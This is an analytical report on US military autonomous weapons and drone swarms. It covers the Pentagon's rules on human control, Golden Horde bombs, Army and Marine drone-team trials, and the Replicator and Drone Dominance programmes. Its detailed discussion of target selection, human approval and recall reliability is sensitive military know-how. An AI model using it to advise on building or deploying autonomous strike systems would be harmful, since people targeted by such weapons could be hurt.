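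About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban, which the US government does not support. In response to calls for a fixed standard of human control, it argues that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. That is a good argument against requiring a person to approve every target in every case, since a ship under attack by dozens of missiles may have no time for it. It is a less convincing argument against limits on area and duration, which weapons are already expected to respect under the directive.

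Specialists disagree too. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a new version because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could make a difference by writing the central role of humans in decisions about force into law. Gallego was more worried that taking people out of those decisions would make it easier to go to war. He had asked Hegseth to explain by 26 June, among other things, how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire.

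The draft Senate defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS noted that it does not spell out what this means, so it would not settle the argument about target groups. Just Security proposes a more modest step that would help more: having the Pentagon explain how its definition applies to cases such as the scattered tanks.

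### Weapons that already chose among targets

Software was choosing among targets after launch long before Golden Horde. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes missiles that release smaller guided weapons, called submunitions, over a group of targets. In one design, the Army Tactical Missile System would carry six submunitions up to 190 miles (about 300 kilometres), and each would search for an armoured vehicle and attack it. Operators selected the group of targets, but nobody chose which vehicle each submunition attacked.

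A crew launching such a missile had less control over the exact target than a crew launching Golden Horde bombs with a shared list of coordinates. If the older missile was acceptable, it is hard to object to the bombs just because they divided up the list.

But the networked bombs differ from the older submunitions in two ways that matter for broader orders. The older submunitions came down close to the group that operators had selected, which limited the targets they could choose, while glide bombs can divert much further. The bombs also share data, so a false detection by one could draw in several others, whereas if an older submunition mistook a tractor for a tank, the Army would waste only that submunition.

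Israel's Harpy drone is a closer precedent for approved descriptions. Since the early 1990s it has been able to detect, attack and destroy radars without anyone selecting the particular radar, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Approved descriptions are easiest to defend for a narrow kind of target, such as a military radar, which can be detected by its transmissions. It would be much harder to write a reliable description of a truck carrying weapons.

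Other weapons have used software only after a person had picked the target. Operators flew early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, for most of the way, though the weapon could keep pursuing a selected target after losing contact. The operator chose a particular object while watching it, which neither the Harpy nor the submunitions allowed.

### When a ground station changes the target

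The Georgia Tech Research Institute, which helped develop the Golden Horde software, confirms that the update in the third flight contained the new target's coordinates and that the bombs selected which of them would attack it.

In the worked example, this would be like a ground operator adding the missile launcher to the list. Of the 81 possible assignments, 65 would still hit something the crew had not chosen, but a person would have chosen it. The update takes the decision away from the crew but does not necessarily give it to software.

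The directive allows this because it requires "an operator" to select the target, but doesn't say the operator must be the person who released the weapon. The duty of care also extends to anyone who directs a weapon's use, so it should cover the person at the ground station. The pilots would remain responsible for releasing the bombs at the right time and place. It would be unfair to blame them for a target that somebody else chose afterwards, unless they had good reason to expect an unlawful one.

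But splitting the decision creates a new risk. A ground operator might approve a strike on a launcher near houses expecting one bomb, but in 33 of the 65 assignments the launcher gets more than one. The pilots might know about friendly troops nearby when the ground operator does not. AFRL has not said whether the F-16 crews received the update or could have stopped it. The White House wants the revised directive to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but a networked weapon can do so only if someone has decided whose order prevails when a crew and a ground operator disagree.

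Updates could also change the bombs' rules of engagement. Colonel Garry Haase, who ran AFRL's munitions directorate, told Military Times that a wider network of sensors and aircraft might one day prompt such changes. A new target adds one object to the shared list, but a new rule could replace the list with an approved description. The crew would then have released a semi-autonomous weapon that became autonomous in flight.

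Software might also send the updates. CSIS wants a system in which an Army surveillance drone could direct a Navy loitering munition that was closer to the target. The munition is semi-autonomous if a person approves the match, but if the software makes the match alone, no operator has selected the target, because the directive defines an operator as a person. A reviewer who looked only at the munition could miss this, since the munition would be flying to the coordinates it had received.

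## Army and Marine Corps trials with air-launched drone teams, 2018–2026

Each Golden Horde bomb had its own seeker, rules and target. The US Army has mostly used separate systems to find targets and to hit them. Since 2020 it has sent small drones ahead of helicopters and ground troops to find targets, then used a cannon, a missile or another drone for the strike. This allows a person to approve the shot, and people did control the strikes in the Army's 2020 and 2021 trials. The Marine Corps started earlier, with a plan for one Marine to direct a group of explosive drones, but has published much less about it.

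### What launched effects do

The Army calls these drones launched effects and treats them as expendable. *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper* (Ballew 2026) describes a family of them with short, medium and long ranges. Some carry sensors, and others carry jammers or explosives.

If helicopters had to land troops near an enemy air-defence radar, one drone could act as a decoy to get the crew to switch the radar on. A second could locate the signal, and a third could jam or destroy the radar before the helicopters came within range. The Army has recently become more interested in using drones as decoys. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that deception is emerging as a main task for uncrewed vehicles in the service's new concept of operations.

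The Army distinguishes launched effects from both ordinary drones and loitering munitions because they work in "wolfpacks" that can collaborate semi-autonomously, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground supports milestone user test of launched effects*. This distinction is hard to maintain, because an armed launched effect that destroys itself on a target does much the same job as a loitering munition, and several of the trials involved no reported collaboration between drones.

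Most of the early trials used the Altius 600, a drone from the company Area-I that Anduril now sells. It weighs 20 to 27 pounds (9 to 12 kilograms), has a range of 276 miles (about 440 kilometres) and can fly for at least four hours.

### Project Convergence 2020

Project Convergence is a series of Army experiments in linking sensors to weapons. The first lasted six weeks at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona and ended with a live-fire demonstration on 23 September 2020. Roque reported for Janes, in *Unmanned-Unmanned teaming*, that the Army launched six Altius drones, some from Black Hawk helicopters in flight and others from a ground rail and the back of a truck. After the demonstration, the Army released two more from a Gray Eagle, a much larger drone, only to show that this was possible.

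The six drones looked for targets and relayed messages, extending the radio network to almost 62 kilometres. They also passed target information to other drones, which the Army called "unmanned-unmanned teaming". But no account describes the six dividing the work among themselves, so they may not have been a swarm. It is also unclear how many people controlled them.

The Army gave more details about how it chose what to shoot. One of the targets was a rocket launcher about 56 kilometres from the Army's gun. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* outlines the engagement, and C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) explains the software. Together they suggest this sequence:

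1. A helicopter and the drones it had launched searched for targets and sent what they found over the radio network. Aviation Week does not specify whether the helicopter or a drone spotted the launcher.
2. Software added the launcher to a shared digital map of friendly and enemy forces.
3. A program called FIRESTORM compared the terrain, the available weapons, their distance from the target and the number of other threats. It recommended a long-range cannon.
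4. An operator approved the recommendation with a few clicks, which sent the order to the gun.
5. The cannon fired and hit the launcher.

The evidence for the fourth step is indirect. C4ISRNET describes operators approving FIRESTORM's choice in an earlier engagement that day, in which a satellite had found the target and the cannon fired 40 kilometres. The other evidence is a general statement by Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the experiment. He told reporters that the software located the targets and "A human then said, Yes, we want to shoot at that target."

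FIRESTORM handled task allocation by matching weapons to targets and keeping two weapons from firing at the same one. A person made the final decision about the target, but only by accepting or rejecting what software had found. The choice of weapon was probably easy to check. According to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*, the demonstrations were to use two sensors, two weapons and two targets, which allows only four ways to assign a weapon to each target.

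Checking the target itself is harder, particularly at the speed the Army wanted. Officials said they had cut the time between collecting sensor data and ordering a weapon to fire from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, and the operator's approval has to fit within those 20 seconds. C4ISRNET reported that in some engagements, operators could send a drone to confirm a threat. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers only about 560 metres in 20 seconds, so the fastest engagements could hardly have included this check unless a drone was already nearby.

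Coffman called the target-recognition software "brittle" and said it needed more training data, so a check would have been useful. The radio links were not fully reliable either. In one engagement, a Gray Eagle sent a target's location to another Gray Eagle, which was supposed to strike the target with a small guided munition, but the link failed and the weapon missed.

The Army was willing to take people out of other decisions. In a news report reposted by the website SDQuébec, Major General Walter Rugen, who ran the Army's helicopter modernisation, said that software had set an aircraft's route to its target without the pilot. "Keeping the aviator out of it was the ingenious thing," Rugen said. A person can still choose the target when software plans the route, but the pilot has a smaller role in deciding where the aircraft goes.

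### EDGE21: three munitions and a change of plan

In May 2021 the Army held the Experimental Demonstration Gateway Exercise (EDGE21), a two-week aviation exercise at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. In the scenario, the Army had to clear enemy weapons from a chain of Pacific islands and then land troops there.

The exercise used four launched effects on its last day, according to Army Times' *US Army aviation exercise unveils unprecedented progress* (2021). Three were Altius drones. A transport plane released one at 18,000 feet, and soldiers of the 82nd Airborne Division fired the other two from tubes on a light vehicle. A Gray Eagle released the fourth, a larger and faster drone.

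The strike began when a crewed reconnaissance jet spotted a radar, a control station and a stand-in for a Russian air-defence system. The larger drone then located them more precisely. The Army sent a loitering munition at each target, and two of the munitions destroyed the radar and the control station at the same moment. The third munition would not have arrived on time because of an undisclosed problem, so the Army called off its attack and recovered it.

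An operator could steer these munitions by live video until impact, according to The War Zone's *Secretive Army Suicide Drone Smashed Mock Air Defenses During Advanced War Games*, so they had a "man in the loop" in a strong sense. The Army aborted the third attack to save an expensive weapon, with no reported doubt about the target. The abort is still rare evidence from a live-fire trial that people could recall a weapon after launch. The crews who dropped the Golden Horde bombs had no reported way to do that.

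People also made the main decisions about the small drones. Data from the drones went to the task force commander, who noticed a possible threat to the north while three Black Hawks were carrying troops to the landing zone. The commander discussed it with the aircrews and changed the plan. After landing, a soldier took control of one of the drones with a tablet and flew it behind a mountain to look for an ambush.

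Army Times reported that the soldier had learned to control the drone and its sensors in under an hour. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Shows Off Future Warfare At The EDGE* names the soldier as Whalen, who had first seen the technology less than two weeks before and thought it "could be more user-friendly". The two accounts are compatible. The handover was useful, but it required a soldier to operate a single drone. EDGE21 therefore showed that people could share drones over a network, which is different from drones dividing work among themselves.

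In October 2021, soldiers from the 82nd Airborne launched drones at the second Project Convergence, according to a photo caption in DVIDS's *Project Convergence 21 Air Launched Effect*. The Army planned to test a much larger group of up to 30 Altius and Coyote drones the following spring, as The War Zone reported in *Army To Test Its Biggest Interactive Drone Swarm Ever Over Utah* (2022).

### EDGE22: the wolfpack

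The Army's largest reported drone team flew at Dugway in spring 2022, during EDGE22. Twenty-eight Altius drones took off in four waves of seven, from aircraft and from ground vehicles that stood in for helicopters, including a truck fitted with several launch tubes. The War Zone's *28-Drone Swarm Just Led The Way For A Simulated Air Assault Mission* (2022) gives the fullest account.

*Interoperability key to successful EDGE22, future conflicts* (Tolson, 2022) describes a separate role for each wave. The first looked for threats and reported back, and the second helped to overwhelm the enemy's defences. The third attacked targets or guided long-range fire onto them, and the fourth checked the damage.

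The Army called this a "wolfpack". In FLYING's *Army Drone Test Evolves from ‘Bee Swarms’ to ‘Wolf Packs’*, an official named Ferguson contrasts it with a "bee swarm", which relies on numbers to confuse an enemy. Rugen told reporters before the exercise that a pack has "an alpha that kind of runs the show" and that each wolf has a duty. If one wolf goes down, another takes over its job (The Watch, 2022).

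If the software worked this way, the pack had a leader and could also heal itself, as the Perdix swarm was meant to. But Rugen was explaining an idea, and the Army has not reported that one drone took over from another at EDGE22, or that it removed drones to test this, as the Perdix team did.

Seven is the best-supported figure for the number of drones that worked as one group. Tolson gives seven as the maximum in one swarm, and an Army spokesperson told The War Zone that the team had worked through various problems to "eventually launch and execute a seven-ship wave". All 28 drones might have been in the air at once, because an Altius can fly for four hours or more and the first wave could still have been flying when the fourth took off.

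Rugen called it the largest interactive swarm "that I'm aware of that's ever occurred". That can be right only if he meant swarms of launched effects, because about six months earlier one user had commanded 174 real vehicles at OFFSET's final exercise.

Accounts also differ on where the operator was. Tolson writes that one pilot on the ground directed the drones. The War Zone was told that a stand-in for a planned scout helicopter controlled them. The stand-in was sometimes a crewed Black Hawk and sometimes an uncrewed Gray Eagle. This may explain the difference, because when it was a Gray Eagle, the person giving the orders must have been elsewhere, most likely on the ground.

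Popular Science's *The Army is testing out ‘wolfpacks’ of swarming drones* calculates that one person did work that would once have taken seven remote pilots. The Army's Aviation & Missile Center gave a lower figure, saying that the same operations would have needed three or four people a year before. The Army's figure is fairer because it compares the new software with what the Army had just been using, not with one pilot per drone. In the Camp Roberts team's earlier trials, operators using conventional software became overloaded at five or six drones, only slightly fewer than the seven handled here.

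The drones at EDGE22 carried reconnaissance equipment and only simulated the "kill". The Army fired a real Hellfire missile from a Black Hawk during the exercise, but nothing links that shot to a target the wolfpack had found. The trial therefore provides some evidence that drones can divide reconnaissance work among themselves, but almost none about how a person would approve an attack by one of them.

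### One Marine and six drones

The Marine Corps had begun with robots that scout for a squad. In April 2016, its Warfighting Laboratory tested a team of air and ground robots in a simulated town inside a building at Quantico, Virginia (Brady, 2016, *Marine Corps Warfighting Lab tests autonomous reconnaissance*). Brady describes the tests as conceptual.

By July 2018 the laboratory wanted one Marine to direct 15 loitering munitions. Captain Matt Cornachio, a project officer there, told reporters that a single operator had already controlled six drones (The Washington Times, 2018). Press reports of that test do not name the drone, describe its mission or mention live warheads, and it is unclear whether the six drones responded to each other.

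The Marines' existing loitering munition, the Switchblade, needed one operator per drone. Cornachio wanted "minimal operator burden" so that front-line troops could hit targets even where crewed aircraft could not help them. C4ISRNET's *The Corps wants 15 suicide drones swarming* also quotes that phrase. In a Military.com report that SDQuébec reposted, Cornachio described a swarm that would add to a company's firepower and carry several kinds of warhead, with some drones delivering explosives and others jamming radios. Cornachio hoped the drones could stay up for three or four hours, though the longest flight in an endurance test that month had lasted nearly two.

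Sputnik's *New US Marine Concept* (2018) quotes Cornachio, via Military.com, as saying that Marines would "give them [the drones] intent and they operate". In 2018 this more likely meant picking a task on a screen than giving the kind of plain-language command that orchestrator software now offers, because Cornachio was worried about Marines having their faces "down in a tablet".

One Marine controlling 15 armed drones would have trouble supervising the last part of each attack. Suppose the Marine has to watch each drone's video for the 30 seconds before impact, as the operator of a man-in-the-loop munition would. The drones would have to attack one at a time, so six attacks would take three minutes and 15 would take seven and a half. That would give the enemy time to react and lose much of the advantage of a swarm. If the drones all attack at once, one person can approve the targets beforehand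 but can't watch every impact. In the reported remarks, Cornachio did not say which of these the Marine Corps intended.

The Navy has worked on similar swarms for both services. It says one or two pilots get a group of drones into the air, and the drones then act as a team. In 2021 The War Zone reported that the Marine Corps was still looking for loitering munitions, including some that Marines could carry and others that aircraft, vehicles or boats could launch. It is unclear whether one Marine ever directed 15 of them.

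### Who decided what

EDGE22 is the best-documented Army trial of drones working as a team. The six-drone test is the best-documented trial in which a single Marine directed a group of drones, but only because there is so little documentation of any others.

| Decision | Army, EDGE22 | Marine Corps, six-drone test |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Army planners wrote the scenario, and one operator gave the drones their tasks | The Warfighting Laboratory ran the test but has not described the mission |
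| Area and limits | The Army chose the test range and the landing zone, but has not published the limits it set for the drones | Not disclosed |
| Task allocation | Each wave had a planned role, and software probably divided the work within a wave | Not disclosed, though the laboratory wanted the drones to work out the details |
| Target | The drones reported simulated enemy positions, and the Army has not said who chose which to attack | Not disclosed |
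| Weapon release | The attacks were simulated, and the Army has not said who approved them | No reported use of live warheads |
| Recall | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

### From test teams to ordinary soldiers

The Army moved EDGE to Yuma for 2023 and 2024. It tested the drones' autonomy at long range against simulated enemy defences, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army Yuma Proving Ground supports milestone user test of launched effects*. It also collected data to improve how the drones collaborate, according to the U.S. Army's *101st Airborne Division support vital to EDGE 24*. Those data could show whether the wolfpack works as Rugen described, but neither account includes results. In 2025, at the fifth Project Convergence, launched effects took off from ground units, Apache helicopters and larger aircraft to make first contact with the enemy, according to Everstine's *Debrief*.

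In August 2025 the Army gave three short-range drones, the Altius 600, the Coyote Block 3 and AEVEX's Atlas, to soldiers from infantry, artillery and aviation units at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state. Daugherty (2025), in *Advancing Army Innovation*, writes that all three met the Army's criteria, which included autonomy, but gives no measurements. One sergeant said that the high level of autonomy reduced the number of people needed. A single drone that flies itself could plausibly do that without coordinating with other drones.

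In June 2026 a Black Hawk crew in Virginia launched and controlled several medium-range launched effects. In DVIDS's *Army conducts successful Launched Effects-Medium Range flight test on Black Hawk* (2026), an Army official called this a first for an Army helicopter. It may be a first only for the medium-range type, because some of the six Altius drones in 2020 also came from Black Hawks, though possibly from more than one helicopter.

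The sixth Project Convergence followed in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, California. Two drones with infrared sensors found a target, and a third, the Long-Range Precision Munition, destroyed it. Ballew writes that medium-range drones sent target coordinates to the corps, a headquarters that commands several divisions, to help it decide what to strike. If the same process applied to this target, people far from the drones and the crew that launched them probably made the decision.

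In a separate shot at Fort Irwin, a crewed aircraft launched another of these munitions, which, in Ballew's words, "independently identified and terminated a high-priority threat". That description leaves the crew's role unclear. Under Directive 3000.09, the munition was semi-autonomous if the crew had selected that particular threat, but autonomous if they had given it only a type of target. The Army plans to field the munition in the 2027 fiscal year.

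Ballew also says that launched effects can network as a wolfpack to overwhelm air defences. The three-drone trial is weak evidence of this, because the two drones that reported a target and the one that attacked it could have had fixed roles throughout. Other soldiers at Fort Irwin used an even simpler method. Scouts launched one drone to spot a target and another to destroy it, according to DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026). The scouts liked having to leave their vehicles less often.

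### The live-fire event in Germany

On 12 November 2026 the Army demonstrated several uncrewed weapons at its Grafenwoehr training area in Germany. A drone first dropped smoke on a target. A launcher on a ground robot called R3NEGADE then sent up a group of smaller drones, which struck the target. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (2026) reports that the smaller drones struck it "autonomously". A second robot carried a Javelin anti-tank missile on a remotely operated mount, though the account does not mention anyone firing it.

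Soldiers do not appear to have flown the robot's drones by hand. The Russian news site Life.ru, citing the Army's website, reported that the drones attacked on their own after launch (*Армия США испытала в Германии робота, запускающего рой ударных дронов*, 2026). Members of the 173rd Airborne Brigade did fly a drone into a target using video from its camera, but Defence Industry Europe describes this as a separate strike.

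*US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) refers to "drone swarms" and coordinated strikes. Defence Industry Europe does not give the number of drones or describe any communication between them, so it is unclear whether they coordinated with each other as a swarm. Several drones can hit the same place without exchanging messages if each has the coordinates, and they could have avoided collisions by launching at set intervals.

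People almost certainly chose the target. Another drone had dropped smoke on it before the robot launched anything, so the team knew where it was. The drones may therefore have been semi-autonomous weapons by the Pentagon's definition, even though the strike was "autonomous" in the ordinary sense that nobody was steering them.

The arrangement could look different in a war. The programme behind the demonstration is meant to store air and ground robots in containers that commanders could place in advance and open remotely. The drones would then have no crew beside them at launch. Someone at a distant headquarters would have to choose the target, perhaps from data sent by other drones, or approve a description and let the drones find something that matched. In October 2026 the Army also announced a new command for autonomous warfare and ordered the creation of autonomous units, according to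 Aviation Week's *Debrief*.

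## Replicator and the software for its drones, 2023–2025

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, an effort to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems across the US military within 18 to 24 months. It began as a plan to buy drones, and in 2024 the Pentagon also hired seven companies to write software that would connect the drones and let them work in groups. By the August 2025 deadline, Replicator had probably delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands. There is no public evidence that a large mixed group of them has acted together.

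### What Hicks promised

The systems would help overcome China's biggest advantage, which Hicks described as "more ships, more missiles, more people" (quoted in Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, *Is Replicator Replicable?*, 2025). An enemy might also have to fire expensive interceptors at cheap drones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

Hicks later put the cost at about $1 billion over two years, a tight budget at American drone prices. Aditi Kumar helped run Replicator as deputy head of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. At an event transcribed in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), Kumar contrasted drones at $150,000 to $200,000 each with a newer target of $10,000 to $50,000. At the higher prices, $1 billion would buy between 5,000 and 6,700 drones, with nothing left for boats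 or software.

Replicator's promise of thousands of systems did not require them to cooperate, so a drone could count towards the total even if it never exchanged a message with another drone. The Congressional Research Service treats swarming as a possible result of Replicator, and thinks it would probably need further advances in AI or networking.

### The systems

Hicks announced the goal before anyone had chosen the systems. She approved a first group in December 2023 and a second in summer 2024, according to *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), a history she wrote with a former Pentagon speechwriter. The armed services did most of the buying, while DIU coordinated the work. The Pentagon has named only some of the systems, because it wanted to keep the details from China.

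| System | What one can do alone |
|---|---|
| Switchblade 600, a loitering munition | Circle, then dive into a target that an operator has picked |
| Altius-600, a drone and loitering munition | Take off from air, land or sea to scout or strike |
| Ghost-X and C-100, small drones | Scout for ground troops |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle, an Air Force drone in development | Test cheaper ways to strike at long range |
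| Uncrewed boats | Not disclosed in detail |

The description of the Altius comes from Rosenberg's *US DoD announces new round of Replicator unmanned aerial vehicle selections*. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Pentagon reportedly chose Anduril's Dive-LD, an uncrewed undersea vehicle. In September 2024 the Pentagon started Replicator 2 to defend bases against small drones.

The first systems reached troops in spring 2024, about nine months after the announcement. T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed the original drone effort until about June 2025, told the Brookings audience about a brigade commander who had started with no modern drones. Replicator supplied Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s, and the commander found them to be among the brigade's most lethal weapons. The brigade's staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. The story is reasonable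 evidence that the drones were useful, but it contains no evidence that they worked as a group.

### ORIENT: keeping the drones connected

In July 2024 DIU asked companies for software to link the drones and to coordinate them. In one request, it cited a lack of "autonomous collaborative technologies" in the department, ExecutiveGov reported. The requests came ten years after the boat trial on the James River and almost three years after OFFSET's last exercise, which suggests that little from those trials had become equipment the services could buy.

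In November, DIU chose seven of the 251 companies that had sent proposals, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon picks programmers to connect its Replicator drone swarms* (2024). Breaking Defense reported that four of them, Aalyria, Higher Ground, IoT/AI and Viasat, won work on ORIENT (Opportunistic, Resilient and Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology). ORIENT was meant to connect hundreds or even thousands of systems across great distances at sea for the Navy's Pacific Fleet, according to DiNardo's *DIU seeks unmanned solutions to solve swarming network challenges at sea* (2024).

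Operators would use the network to direct different types of drones and redirect them in real time. Defense Daily reported that DIU preferred designs that let drones join or leave the network automatically. The software also had to route messages across several kinds of radio link so that the group stayed connected when an enemy blocked some of them.

DIU wanted a way to broadcast new orders in one direction only, according to ExecutiveGov. A drone can receive such an order without transmitting, which makes it harder for an enemy to find, but the operator gets no confirmation. Suppose an operator recalls 1,000 drones and each has a 95 per cent chance of receiving the message. About 50 would carry on with their mission. If the operator sends the message three times and each failure is independent, the expected number falls to

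1,000 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.1.

A drone that missed the first message because of jamming would probably miss the repeats too. If the drones were armed, the operator would not know which ones were still attacking.

### Autonomous Collaborative Teaming: getting them to act together

The other three companies, Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero, won contracts for Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT). DefenseScoop reported that their job was "the automated coordination of swarms of hundreds or thousands of uncrewed assets". DIU did not disclose the value of the contracts.

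Anduril promised software that would coordinate thousands of systems without radio contact or satellite navigation, according to ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024). ASDNews' *L3Harris Selected to Develop Autonomous Swarms Prototype* (2024) describes a single command system that L3Harris was building for aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. Both are company announcements of work that had barely begun, so they do not show that the software could do these things.

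The public record gives only an outline of how operators and software divide the work. *US DIU awards software contracts for Replicator initiative* (Mukherjee, 2024) lists user interfaces, collaboration tools and network management tools among the vendors' tasks. An operator would presumably give the group its task and change it when necessary, while the software would decide which drone did what.

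It is less clear who would choose the targets. The Congressional Research Service quotes an official who expected the software to help systems collaborate "to create lethal effects" and respond to a changing situation. If a group of drones loses contact with its operators and a new target appears, the software might have to decide whether to attack it, which could make the group an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

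Allen told the Brookings audience that the decision to send a weapon to kill a tank would become more important as machines took over the steps that follow. Placing the human decision at that point is reasonable if the operator has a particular tank in mind, but less so if the order is to find tanks. Kumar expected the organisational and human questions, including where human judgment is appropriate, to take longer to settle than the technology.

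### Colliding boats

The most detailed public account of a test describes a failure. In July 2025 the Navy was demonstrating autonomous boats off the California coast when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The two boats came from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water.

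A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Replicator depended on such systems working together because it bought vehicles and coordination software from different companies. It is unclear from this account whether software or a person was steering the boat that hit the other one.

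After the collision, DIU indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose software controlled some of the boats. This may well have been the company's ACT contract, which also covered boats, though Reuters did not name ACT. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety and capability of its product.

Kumar defended the testing that August, saying the department was learning a lot and "blowing up some boats". This is a fair defence, since engineers run tests partly to find faults. But Kumar also said "we're not there yet" on coordinating identical or mixed systems, and described a step change in complexity above about 30 systems. Part of the reason may be that, as with Perdix, the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of vehicles.

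In OFFSET, one user had controlled far more than 30 vehicles, but Replicator's boats and drones had to work over much greater distances than those in OFFSET's mock town, and some carried weapons.

### How many systems arrived

The Pentagon has kept the exact number secret. The best public evidence is Allen's statement that Replicator had delivered "hundreds of drones" by the time he left, with thousands more on contract.

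The Congressional Research Service wrote that the department had fielded only hundreds by summer 2025, but its source was one former official, apparently Allen. The Washington Times (2025) cited the Congressional Research Service. The three accounts therefore rest on one person, who left about two months before the deadline. Haley and colleagues mention a DIU official's statement that "hundreds" of Switchblades had arrived, but it is unclear whether this is independent evidence.

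The Wall Street Journal, citing informed sources, reported in September 2025 that the Pentagon had missed its goal, according to the Taipei Times (2025). DIU had said as late as August that it was on track. Hicks, who left office in January 2025, and Sherman write that they "cannot say for sure" whether industry delivered enough in time.

If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, the Pentagon would have needed to deliver more than 1,000 systems in the last two or three months. That was possible with thousands on order, but no official has published a figure showing that it happened. The Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of Replicator in July 2024, and the Congressional Research Service still described the review as ongoing in January 2026. On the evidence so far, the Pentagon most likely missed its goal, though outsiders cannot calculate by how much.

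### Why it fell short

Former officials and industry sources gave The Washington Times several explanations:

- The Pentagon's buying process was too slow to turn contracts into equipment within two years.
- DIU favoured new companies, some of which had only prototypes.
- Natural disasters, including wildfires in California, may have disrupted some factories.
- The Trump administration treated Replicator as a low priority when it took over in January 2025.
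- The armed services bought fewer drones during the change of administration, and DIU had to make up for some of the loss.

Funding also arrived late. Hicks and Sherman point out that Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. They also mention that fires and high winds caused shutdowns at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade. The shutdowns could explain a delay in one important weapon, but not in the whole programme.

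The claim about political neglect is harder to judge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in written testimony in June 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides", but this does not prove that the programme had his attention that January. The slow buying process was predictable, and Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had warned Congress in October 2023 that the buying system was "simply not capable" of meeting such a timetable except in very limited circumstances.

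The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them, Responsible Statecraft reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Kumar admitted that he had concentrated on hardware at first and said that "the real challenge ended up being on the software side". Allen's team had to spend about six months gathering the Pentagon's data on autonomous systems from separate parts of the department before developers could use it.

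Replicator's supporters reply that its main purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys. As an example, Hicks and Sherman say that checking what commanders need and choosing systems to match can take one to two years, because each office waits for the one before it. They say Replicator's team put the offices on the same secure call and finished the first selection in under four months.

Faster selection is a real achievement, even though the claim comes from the person who started the programme. It is less certain that Replicator caused the larger drone purchases that followed, because the war in Ukraine gave the Pentagon a strong reason to buy drones anyway. Faster selection also does not make up for a missed delivery goal, since troops cannot use a drone that is still on order.

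### Bought, connected or acting together

Buying drones does not by itself create a swarm, though reports on Replicator often treat the two as the same. If 1,000 Switchblades each have their own operator, they are still separate weapons. Connecting them lets an operator send any of them a new order, but the operator may still have to decide what each one does. The drones act together only if the group also has collective autonomy.

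The public evidence that the Pentagon bought drones is good. It has named several models, and Allen confirmed that hundreds had reached troops. The public evidence on connecting them is mainly requirements and contracts, and there are no published results from ORIENT. The evidence that they can act together is weaker still. It includes company promises, but there was also a collision, and Kumar said the technology was not ready.

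Secret tests may have gone better. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said in December 2025 that his command was running simulations and live exercises with Replicator's systems in secure places, according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025). He did not say how many drones took part or whether they coordinated.

### The handover and the purchases of 2026

By then DIU no longer ran the programme. The Pentagon confirmed to The Washington Times (2025) that it had moved the entire Replicator portfolio to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new organisation under US Special Operations Command. Replicator 2 went to a separate counter-drone task force. Some insiders feared that special operations forces would keep the benefits to themselves. Others told the newspaper that DIU had always planned to pass the programme on.

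DAWG concentrated on larger, one-way attack drones, which suit the distances of the Pacific. It received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. By May 2026 the Pentagon had a far bigger plan, which Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) describes. DAWG also returned to the software problem with a contest for programs that could command mixed groups in plain language.

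The largest known drone orders of 2026 came from a different effort, the Drone Dominance Program, which buys small attack drones for small units. Vendors compete in trials called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the drones. The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones after the first Gauntlet and planned to buy about 60,000 after the second, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 by 2027.

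Operators probably fly most of these drones one at a time. Breaking Defense compares them to the first-person-view drones in Ukraine, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera, and Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* notes that Ukrainian units use one operator per drone. In the second Gauntlet, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models. All 11 models that flew the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres, while only 24 per cent of drones in the first Gauntlet reached 10 kilometres. Swarm Defense Technologies was among the successful vendors, but Harper reports no test of drones dividing up targets or responding to each other.

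## Commanding mixed drone groups in plain language, 2026

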